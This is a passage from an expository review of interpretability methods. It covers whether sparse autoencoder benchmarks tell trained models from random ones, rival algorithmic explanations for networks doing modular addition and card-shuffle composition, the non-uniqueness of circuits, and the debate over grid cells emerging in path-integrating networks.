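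Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data for which they knew the true features. They created 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 at a time to make each activation. Some features occurred far more often than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

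When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of 3,200 with an explained variance of about 0.67. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right features. It is harder to tell how often real SAEs fail in this way, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike those in language, and TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma.

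### Do the benchmarks notice a random SAE?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Among other checks, he compared a trained SAE for Gemma with two damaged versions. One had its feature directions shuffled, so each feature responded to the right inputs but pointed in the wrong direction. The other had random weights throughout and thresholds that kept the usual number of features active.

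| Benchmark | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

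The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on all six benchmarks. This is compatible with the results of Korznikov and colleagues, because each of their baselines had at least one trained part, while Chanin's random SAE had only its thresholds adjusted. The benchmarks can distinguish a fully trained SAE from a random one, but they are often poor at distinguishing it from one in which only some parts were trained.

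A probing score of 0.744 might still look respectable next to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and Chanin warns that a reader could mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one. The first three benchmarks in the table also did not detect the shuffled directions, because they use only the encoder. These benchmarks therefore can't support claims about the directions, which researchers use when they add a feature to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

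Of the three benchmarks that detected a difference, Chanin recommends abandoning two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, for other reasons. In some settings, scores on both fell as SAEs received more training. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This leaves causal editing, on which the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the fully trained one.

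Benchmark noise also affects how to interpret a near match. Chanin ran the same tests on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with a single feature, two SAEs tested once each had to differ by at least 0.035 before the difference was reliable, and the headline gap between trained and frozen SAEs was about 0.03. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which helps, but an imprecise test will make any baseline appear to match a trained SAE. The larger version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, needed a difference of only 0.004 and was the most reliable benchmark in the audit.

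### What a random network already contains

A defender of these methods can reply that random networks are not empty. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the feature directions and most of the strengths in *z* are zero. If a random layer multiplies the input by a matrix *W*, the result is

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The strengths *z* are unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE trained on the output can find the same features as one trained on the input. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this kind of structure and sometimes strengthened it. They left open which of the two effects explains their results with Pythia. Either way, an SAE that finds interpretable features in a random network may be describing that network correctly.

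This objection is sound, and it limits what a failed comparison can show. If an analysis succeeds equally often on trained and random networks, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should neither raise nor lower a researcher's belief. BERT's lower layers contain information about parts of speech, and BERT may well use it, even though a random network preserves much of the same information. The comparison does undermine the claim that training created the structure, or that a layer computed it. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

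The objection is weaker when the structure is not directly visible in the input. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess networks in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. No single symbol in a game record corresponds to a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, so a random network cannot simply carry that feature over from its input. Similarly, multilayer probes read the board far more accurately from the trained Othello-GPT than from a randomised version. Comparisons with random networks are therefore most informative for properties that a network would have to work out. For properties that individual words reveal, the useful measure is how much the trained network adds to what the random one already shows.

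A higher score on a trained network than on a random one is only weak evidence for a proposed structure, because the two networks differ in many ways and any of them may explain the gap. The black-and-white labels for Othello-GPT passed this test easily but were the wrong labels. Random networks can also satisfy some causal tests, which raises the problem of identifiability for explanations of a whole algorithm.

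## When a circuit matches a known algorithm, has the algorithm been found?

The most ambitious claims in interpretability describe the whole procedure a network uses to turn its input into its output. Small networks trained on arithmetic are good for checking such claims, because researchers understand the task completely and can run the network on every possible input. Even so, research teams have disagreed about which algorithm these networks use.

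### Addition on a clock

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised those sums, and began to get the others right only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy grokking.

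Nanda and colleagues reported that the trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 10 + 3, the first gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. The network then gives every candidate answer c the score

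cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle of one step. The right answer scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the clock, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the answer itself. The network avoids near ties by using five clocks at once, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn. If the five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and each neighbour gets about −2.

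The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula that used only one of the five frequencies. Removing any of these frequencies from the output clearly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, which would be expected if the rest was noise left over from memorisation.

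### A second way to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input position contributes, and the other had its attention held constant. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and added perfectly, but only the one with ordinary attention followed the clock algorithm.

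The other network averages the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1, which is at 30°. The midpoint between 6 and 7 lies at 195°, which doubles to 390°, or 30° again. All pairs that add up to 1 have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, which gave the algorithm its name. It needs absolute values but does not need to multiply the two inputs together, an operation that attention makes easier.

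The method has a weakness that the clock algorithm lacks. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, whether they are 1 and 7 (which add up to 8) or 2 and 8 (which add up to 10). This shows up in the scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is 1 when the inputs are equal and 0 when they are opposite. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from each network, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b. The other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

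The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, but the clock formula also explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock algorithm might have accepted the 75% as a good fit with some noise.

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the clock algorithm in networks like the one Nanda and colleagues had studied, but showed that networks can also learn a different algorithm. Changing a network's width or how freely its attention could vary was enough to switch between the two, and some networks may combine them. Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues successfully trained, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) seeks a more abstract description that would cover the different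 circuits.

Researchers can also miss a familiar algorithm because they use a familiar tool. Earlier studies of modular multiplication had found a dense mixture of all frequencies, which suggested that networks' multiplication is harder to understand than their addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture came from using a frequency analysis suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition when numbers are written as powers of the same base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. An analysis based on these exponents finds only a few frequencies and shows that the network does use a clock. The colours of Othello discs had likewise seemed complex because of how researchers chose to describe them.

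### Shuffling five cards

In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, since one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two rearrangements and name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in order. They also trained networks on the same task for several other groups.

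Their explanation came from representation theory, which uses matrices to study groups. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two shuffles. The simplest useful one, the sign representation, assigns +1 to shuffles with an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The "standard" representation uses 4-by-4 matrices. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a clock, so the theory extends the earlier finding to any group.

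Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives each candidate c the score

trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. In the main network, the sign and standard representations together explained 85% of the variation in the scores. The researchers could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle from the activations, and removing its standard-representation version raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55.

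The hypothesis came from mathematics. The paper's acknowledgements trace the project to a conversation at a party and credit Sam Marks with the core idea of the algorithm. Starting from a theory is legitimate, but most of the measurements that followed showed how much of the network the theory's matrices could account for.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of a subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 shuffles that leave card 1 where it is. Combining each of its members with the same further shuffle gives a coset, such as the 24 shuffles that move card 1 to place 5.

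A neuron can use cosets to check whether card 1 ends up in place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to an intermediate place, and the second moves the card in some intermediate place to place 5. Suppose the neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five possible intermediate places and subtracts the number for one of these two places from the number for the other. If the difference is 0, the two places are the same and card 1 ends up in place 5. If it is not 0, the network can lower the scores of all 24 shuffles that would put card 1 there. The neuron also outputs 0 for negative differences, so a second neuron with the signs reversed must detect those. Checking all 25 combinations of card and place identifies the combined shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

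Matrix scoring and counting shared cosets can fit the same scores because they rank the candidates in the same order. For the standard representation, the trace of a shuffle's matrix is the number of cards the shuffle leaves in place, minus 1. A candidate's matrix score is therefore the number of cards it puts in the same place as the right answer does, minus 1. The right answer agrees with itself on all five cards and scores 4, and a candidate that differs by one swap agrees on three and scores 2. Even if the network's scores follow this pattern closely, they can't show which algorithm produced them.

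### Testing the rival accounts

Stander and colleagues argued for cosets mainly because matrix multiplication does not predict that neurons will take constant values on cosets, and because they found no evidence of matrix multiplication beyond the trivial case of the signs. They also made several changes to 128 trained networks, and each change had the effect that the coset account predicted.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated these causal tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so its networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The table gives average accuracy.

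| Change to the network | Shuffling five cards (%) | Adding modulo 53 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 99.55 |
| Swap the vectors for the two inputs | 1 | 3.85 |
| Reverse the signs of both inputs | 100 | 99.69 |
| Reverse the signs of one input | 0 | 0 |
| Replace each neuron's output rule with the absolute value | 100 | 99.88 |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88 | 49.80 |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98 | 83.17 |

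Each change affected both kinds of network in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had been especially struck that taking the absolute value lowered the loss, which they thought the matrix account did not predict. But it lowered the loss in the addition networks too. These tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it, because networks with a different algorithm also passed.

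Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described real properties of the neurons, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The standard representation has five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card, and a shuffle's matrix rearranges these vectors just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. The numbers that a neuron assigns to the intermediate places are the positions of the five vectors along a single direction. These numbers are constant on cosets because they depend only on where a card goes, and they fit the representation because its matrices move the vectors. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron input with both properties must have this form.

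Their account also explains two previously puzzling facts. Each neuron in these networks uses only one representation, even though a function can be constant on cosets and still mix several. Networks also learn the standard representation much more often than another that also uses 4-by-4 matrices. The smallest suitable set of vectors for the standard representation has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. For the other representation, the smallest set has ten members, so a complete circuit needs 10² = 100.

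Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs about accuracy. They built an idealised network that follows an explanation exactly and calculated how far the right answer's score exceeds the others in that network. They then calculated how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Where the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy in less time than it takes to run the network on every input.

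For 100 networks trained on five cards, the coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0% because it leaves too many of the weights unspecified. The new account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks and took about a third as long as a full check. For roughly half of them it guaranteed nothing, although all 100 had both of the properties that the earlier teams had found. On inspection, many of these networks departed from the new account in identifiable ways. Wu and colleagues warn that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, since a proof can also fail because its calculation is cruder than necessary. So the dispute has a good answer for about half of the 100 networks, on a task that mathematicians understand completely.

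### Two circuits for one logic gate

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual criteria for circuits single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test each one.

The simplest task was exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs A and B is true. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". A small invented network shows how both descriptions can fit. Its first layer has three neurons, *either* (A or B), *both* (A and B) and *first* (a copy of A). Its second layer has two:

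*p* is 1 if *either* − *both* + *first* is at least 2

*q* is 1 if *either* − *both* − *first* is at least 1

The output is 1 if *p* or *q* is 1.

| A | B | *either* | *both* | *first* | *p* | *q* | Output | *q* if *first* is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

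In the complete network, *p* detects A without B and *q* detects B without A. If a researcher deletes *first* and *p* by setting them to 0, the remaining circuit of *either*, *both* and *q* still gets every answer right, but *q* now computes all of XOR. The two circuits reproduce the network's behaviour equally well, although *q* has a different function in each. Preferring the simpler circuit would be a mistake here, because *q* is inactive in the complete network when only A is true.

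Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates. Some of this variety matters less than the totals suggest, because adding a neuron that makes no difference to a working circuit produces another working circuit. Still, none of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 for the smallest networks to 910,000 for the largest. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because it left less spare capacity.

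### Interchange interventions

Causal tests seem a natural way to choose between explanations. One such test, the interchange intervention, is a form of activation patching that checks whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher runs the algorithm on two inputs and copies the value of one variable from the second run into the first. The researcher then runs the network on the same inputs and does the same with the activation of the neuron thought to match that variable. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A high score is supposed to show that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description whose parts respond to changes as the network's parts do.

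Both descriptions of the invented XOR network get a perfect score. For example, if the first input is A = 0, B = 0 and the second is A = 0, B = 1, copying *either* from the second run into the first changes the output from 0 to 1, as "A or B, but not both" predicts. Copying *q* also changes it to 1, as "A without B, or B without A" predicts. Both descriptions also predict the correct output for every other pair of inputs and every variable. The tests don't detect that the network carries out one calculation and then the other, which neither description mentions.

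Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on the real XOR network and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

A researcher can also match an algorithm's variables to directions in activation space, or to more complicated functions of the activations, instead of to single neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on these functions. Even a network with random weights can then seem to carry out an algorithm it never learned.

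A test that maps a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can succeed because the mapping itself supplies the algorithm. Suppose the four inputs to XOR lead to four different activations. An unrestricted mapping can act as a lookup table that lists the value of every variable for each activation. When the test swaps in a variable's value from another input, the mapping can return whichever activation makes the rest of the network give the output that the algorithm requires, so the test succeeds even though the algorithm is in the table. Large probes raise the same worry when they learn a task from their own training examples.

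Most studies therefore allow only linear mappings, on the assumption that networks encode features as directions. This is a substantial assumption, and interchange accuracy can't confirm it. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex the mappings can be if researchers drop the assumption.

### When a patch wakes a dormant pathway

Linear mappings can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues' "interpretability illusion" arises when a patch along one direction activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose an activation is (1, 0) when the right answer is "Mary" and (−1, 0) when it is "John". Nothing later in the network depends on the first number. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but the output would change to "John" if it became negative.

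Now the researcher patches only the diagonal direction (1, 1). The part of (1, 0) along this diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), and the part of (−1, 0) is (−0.5, −0.5). Replacing one with the other gives

(1, 0) − (0.5, 0.5) + (−0.5, −0.5) = (0, −1)

The second number is now negative and the output changes to "John". This makes the diagonal seem to carry the network's decision, even though copying the whole activation, (−1, 0), would not have changed the output.

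Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (not the team that studied card shuffles) replied in defence of distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to patch. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's team argued, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states what it wants from an explanation. That seems right for someone who only wants to steer a model, since the diagonal patch reliably changes the answer. But it does not help someone who wants to know how the network chose "Mary" in the first place, and people who claim to have found a network's algorithm usually mean that they know this.

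### How far can researchers narrow the choice?

Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity, the most obvious criterion for choosing between competing explanations, did not single one out in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different explanation. Restricting the mapping is more useful, provided that researchers state the restriction and treat their conclusion as depending on it.

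Stricter tests can rule out the smaller circuit in the XOR example. It fails if the researcher compares *q* with its activity in the complete network instead of checking only the output. It also fails if the deleted neurons take values from other inputs instead of 0. For example, when both inputs are true, *first* is 1 and *p* is 0. If the neurons are fixed at those values, *q* never responds and the output is always 0. Méloux and colleagues recommend that an explanation account for all of a network's states and justify leaving any part out. The proofs for card shuffles come close to this, since every weight the explanation fails to predict weakens the guarantee. Researchers can also check their methods on networks built to run a known algorithm.

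For large language models, nobody can list all the possible explanations, but there are signs of the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative sets of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one experiment, the researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they set the neurons to zero or gave them values from other inputs.

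*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that evidence for circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. It cites Miller and colleagues, who found that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model are very sensitive to seemingly minor choices of method. The circuits the paper compared were also not functionally interchangeable, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

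*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, were much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differed between tasks, but also varied between examples of the same task. A researcher who looked only at large components could therefore find a stable circuit for a task and name it after an algorithm, even though much the same components would have turned up for almost any other task.

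## Do trained networks develop the brain's grid cells?

In 2018, two teams reported that networks trained to keep track of their position had developed units resembling grid cells, neurons that help mammals represent where they are. This seemed to explain why brains have grid cells. Later work showed that the pattern depended heavily on how researchers had encoded the correct answers during training.

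### Grid cells and path integration

A place cell, in the brain's hippocampus, is active when an animal is in one or a few particular places. A grid cell, in the nearby entorhinal cortex, is active at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each place has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells belong to a handful of groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. The spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

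Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements:

new position = old position + velocity × time

In this way, an animal that walks 3 metres east and 4 metres north in the dark can work out that its starting point is 5 metres away.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories about grid cells, explains why a module suits this task. If one cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This rule works everywhere in the room. A single module can't distinguish places that are one lattice spacing apart, but several modules together can. Along a line, for example, modules with spacings of 30 and 40 centimetres repeat the same combination of active cells only every 120 centimetres.

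### The 2018 reports

In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a 100-unit recurrent network, which carries its activations forward from one moment to the next. The network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalised large weights and high activity. Some units developed grid-like maps, while others responded near walls or in parallel bands. The wall-related units appeared first, as the corresponding cells do in young rats. Cueva and Wei concluded that grid cells may be a natural way for the brain to represent space efficiently.

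The match was imperfect, because the lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas. Real grid cells usually fire in a triangular lattice even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei acknowledged this and suggested testing rats raised in a single square environment.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a more complex network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. In one layer, 129 of 512 units (25%) had significantly hexagonal maps, and repeating the training 100 times gave similar proportions. The grid spacings fell into three clusters, with a ratio of about 1.5 between neighbouring clusters. Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations had emerged "in a generic network trained to path integrate". The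 Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* reported that Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, was struck that a model "coming from a totally different perspective" had produced the pattern.

The word "generic" was too strong. Banino and colleagues themselves reported that the grid-like units did not appear without regularisation such as dropout, which in their network randomly switched off half of that layer's units at each step. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, also found that the units' grid scores, which measure sixfold symmetry, were no higher than those of smoothed random noise.

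### How a training target can contain a grid

Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons and explained how in a theory first published in 2019. They required the units' activity never to be negative, and they changed the shape of the simulated place cells in the training target. A simple target cell follows a Gaussian curve, which peaks at the centre of the cell's place and falls off smoothly around it. Subtracting a wider Gaussian gives a "centre-surround" cell, which has a ring of negative values around its positive centre.

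The network computes each target cell's activity as a weighted sum of its units' activities, so weighted sums of the units' maps have to approximate the target maps. The patterns that do this best are the ones that account for most of the variation in the target maps. If the target cells' maps all have the same shape and cover the room evenly, these patterns are waves, which look like parallel stripes of high and low activity across the floor.

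The shape of the target cells determines which waves are strongest. For a Gaussian of width 1, the strength of a wave with frequency *k* is

e^(−*k*²/2)

If we subtract a Gaussian that is twice as wide but has the same total, the strength becomes

e^(−*k*²/2) − e^(−2*k*²)

| Frequency *k* | Gaussian target | Centre-surround target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no stripes) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
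| 1 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Gaussian target favours a flat pattern with no stripes. The centre-surround target favours stripes with a frequency of about 0.96, which repeat about every 6.5 units of distance (2π/0.96). Doubling both widths would double that spacing, so researchers set the grid's spacing when they choose the target.

Stripes in every direction are equally useful, and without further constraints the network learns irregular mixtures of them. The ban on negative activity favours a mixture of three equal waves whose stripes cross at 60°, because their sum goes less far below zero than that of two waves at right angles. The three waves add up to values between −1.5 and 3, and the two waves to values between −2 and 2. The peaks of the three-wave pattern form a hexagonal lattice.

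None of these steps involves movement. Sorscher and colleagues showed this with a simpler network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration. It also developed hexagonal grids when it had centre-surround cells and a similar constraint against negative values.

### Eleven thousand networks

In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the link to path integration in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on the task, varying the type of recurrent network, the units' output rule, the training algorithm, the measure of error, dropout and the random starting point. They also compared five encodings of the target: x and y coordinates, distance and angle, Gaussian place cells, and two kinds of centre-surround cell.

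A network passed the navigation test if its average error was below 10 centimetres. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

The 10% depends on which settings the researchers included, so it is not the probability that an arbitrary path-integrating network will develop grid cells. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the figure. The comparison between targets is more informative. Networks learned to navigate with coordinates, distance and angle, and Gaussian cells as targets, but none of these produced grids. Grids appeared only with centre-surround targets, and only with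 some of those.

Even the exact form of the subtraction mattered. The earlier papers described subtracting two Gaussians of equal height, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that the code first scaled each one to the same total. On a two-dimensional floor, a Gaussian of the same height and twice the width has four times the total, so the strength at *k* = 0 becomes 1 − 4 = −3. This is larger in magnitude than the strength of any wave, so the flat pattern dominates. Networks trained on the formula in the papers failed to develop grids. In a dense search of other subtractions that the theory allowed, only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the version in the code, and two runs with the same settings as that one but different random starting points did poorly.

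Other properties of the grids came from the target. Their spacing depended on the width of the target cells, and almost every network developed only one module. When Schaeffer and colleagues made each target cell active in several places and varied the widths, as in real place cells, the networks still navigated accurately but the grids disappeared.

Here, the researchers' expectations could affect the result through the design of the training task, before anyone analysed a network. The trained networks did contain grids, and comparing them with randomised networks would not have exposed the problem, because random networks lack grids. Researchers exposed it by changing the task, either replacing only the target or removing only path integration.

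In the McGovern Institute's article, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, distinguished prediction from "postdiction." If a network suggests an unknown mechanism and researchers then look for it in the brain, they learn something whatever the outcome. Getting a network with many adjustable settings to reproduce a known pattern is less surprising.

### The reply and what both sides accept

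Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, the reply described their challenge as an accusation of "non-transparent fine-tuning", argued that the theory already covered their results, and disputed two of their findings.

One dispute concerned the width of the target cells. The reply reported that grids were robust to changes in width, but it tested only widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues had found grids fragile across a range of 8 to 20 centimetres, and they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with networks as large as those in the reply. The two results are compatible, because grids can be stable within a narrow range and disappear outside it.

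The other dispute was about Gaussian targets. Sorscher and colleagues released code that produced square lattices from these targets, as their theory predicts for wide Gaussians in a small room. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more complex network, similar to Banino and colleagues', with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without worsening path integration. They also found that networks with no negative activity often developed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, although the theory favours hexagons.

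Both sides accept that learning to path-integrate is not enough to produce hexagonal grids in these networks, and that the form of the target matters. Sorscher and colleagues call centre-surround outputs "essential" in the summary of their 2023 paper. These outputs are central to the dispute, but the paper's highlights list only path integration and nonnegative firing.

They still disagree about how much the extra ingredients weaken the explanation. Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for precise settings "clearly not fatal", because the brain could use those settings. A reviewer of their article objected that researchers who adjust a model until it produces grid cells can't also use it as strong evidence of what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a model with very specific settings can still be useful if researchers state the limits of their claims. A narrow range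 of settings would be acceptable if independent evidence showed that the brain falls within it, but recordings of place cells suggest that it doesn't, because they do not show the negative surround.

### Does path integration matter at all?

The hexagonal pattern can arise without path integration, but the shared orientation of grid cells in a real module is harder to obtain. Networks trained only to reproduce centre-surround cells develop lattices in two orientations, 30° apart. Adding path integration aligns them.

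Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best way to represent space with a limited number of neurons under different objectives. A "linear" objective keeps rewarding the network for separating the representations of two places even when they are already distinct. Under a "nonlinear" objective, that reward stops once the representations are distinct enough, so the network mainly separates places whose representations are still too similar.

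| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one active place | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several active places | Several grid modules |

With plenty of neurons, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that also allows path integration. On this account, path integration contributes to the emergence of grid cells but is not sufficient to produce them. This fits the evidence better than the 2018 claim or the view that grids come only from the target.

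The conclusion is still provisional. Dorrell and Whittington helped develop the theory they favour, and after criticism from reviewers they agreed to tone down their account of the experimental evidence. Disrupting grid cells in mice impairs path integration, but the disruption is not perfectly precise. Schaeffer and colleagues built a model that produces several modules without a place-cell target. However, its training objective includes a term for preserving distances, and Dorrell and Whittington show that such a term can also favour waves of a particular spacing.

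Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which standard recurrent networks tracked position with band-like units and could do so without their grid-like units. The grid-like units seem to help these networks reproduce the target rather than navigate, so a network's units can look very similar to the brain's grid cells even when the network uses a different mechanism.

### Networks that predict brain recordings

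Another way to compare a network with a brain is to predict recordings of neurons from weighted sums of the network's activations. Nayebi and colleagues had found in 2021 that path-integrating networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspected that the best networks simply offered the regression more varied patterns to combine. They measured this variety with the participation ratio:

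(sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

These are the variances along the main directions of the network's activity. Four equal variances give a ratio of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse recordings better. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but other groups found similar relationships in monkey vision and human hearing.

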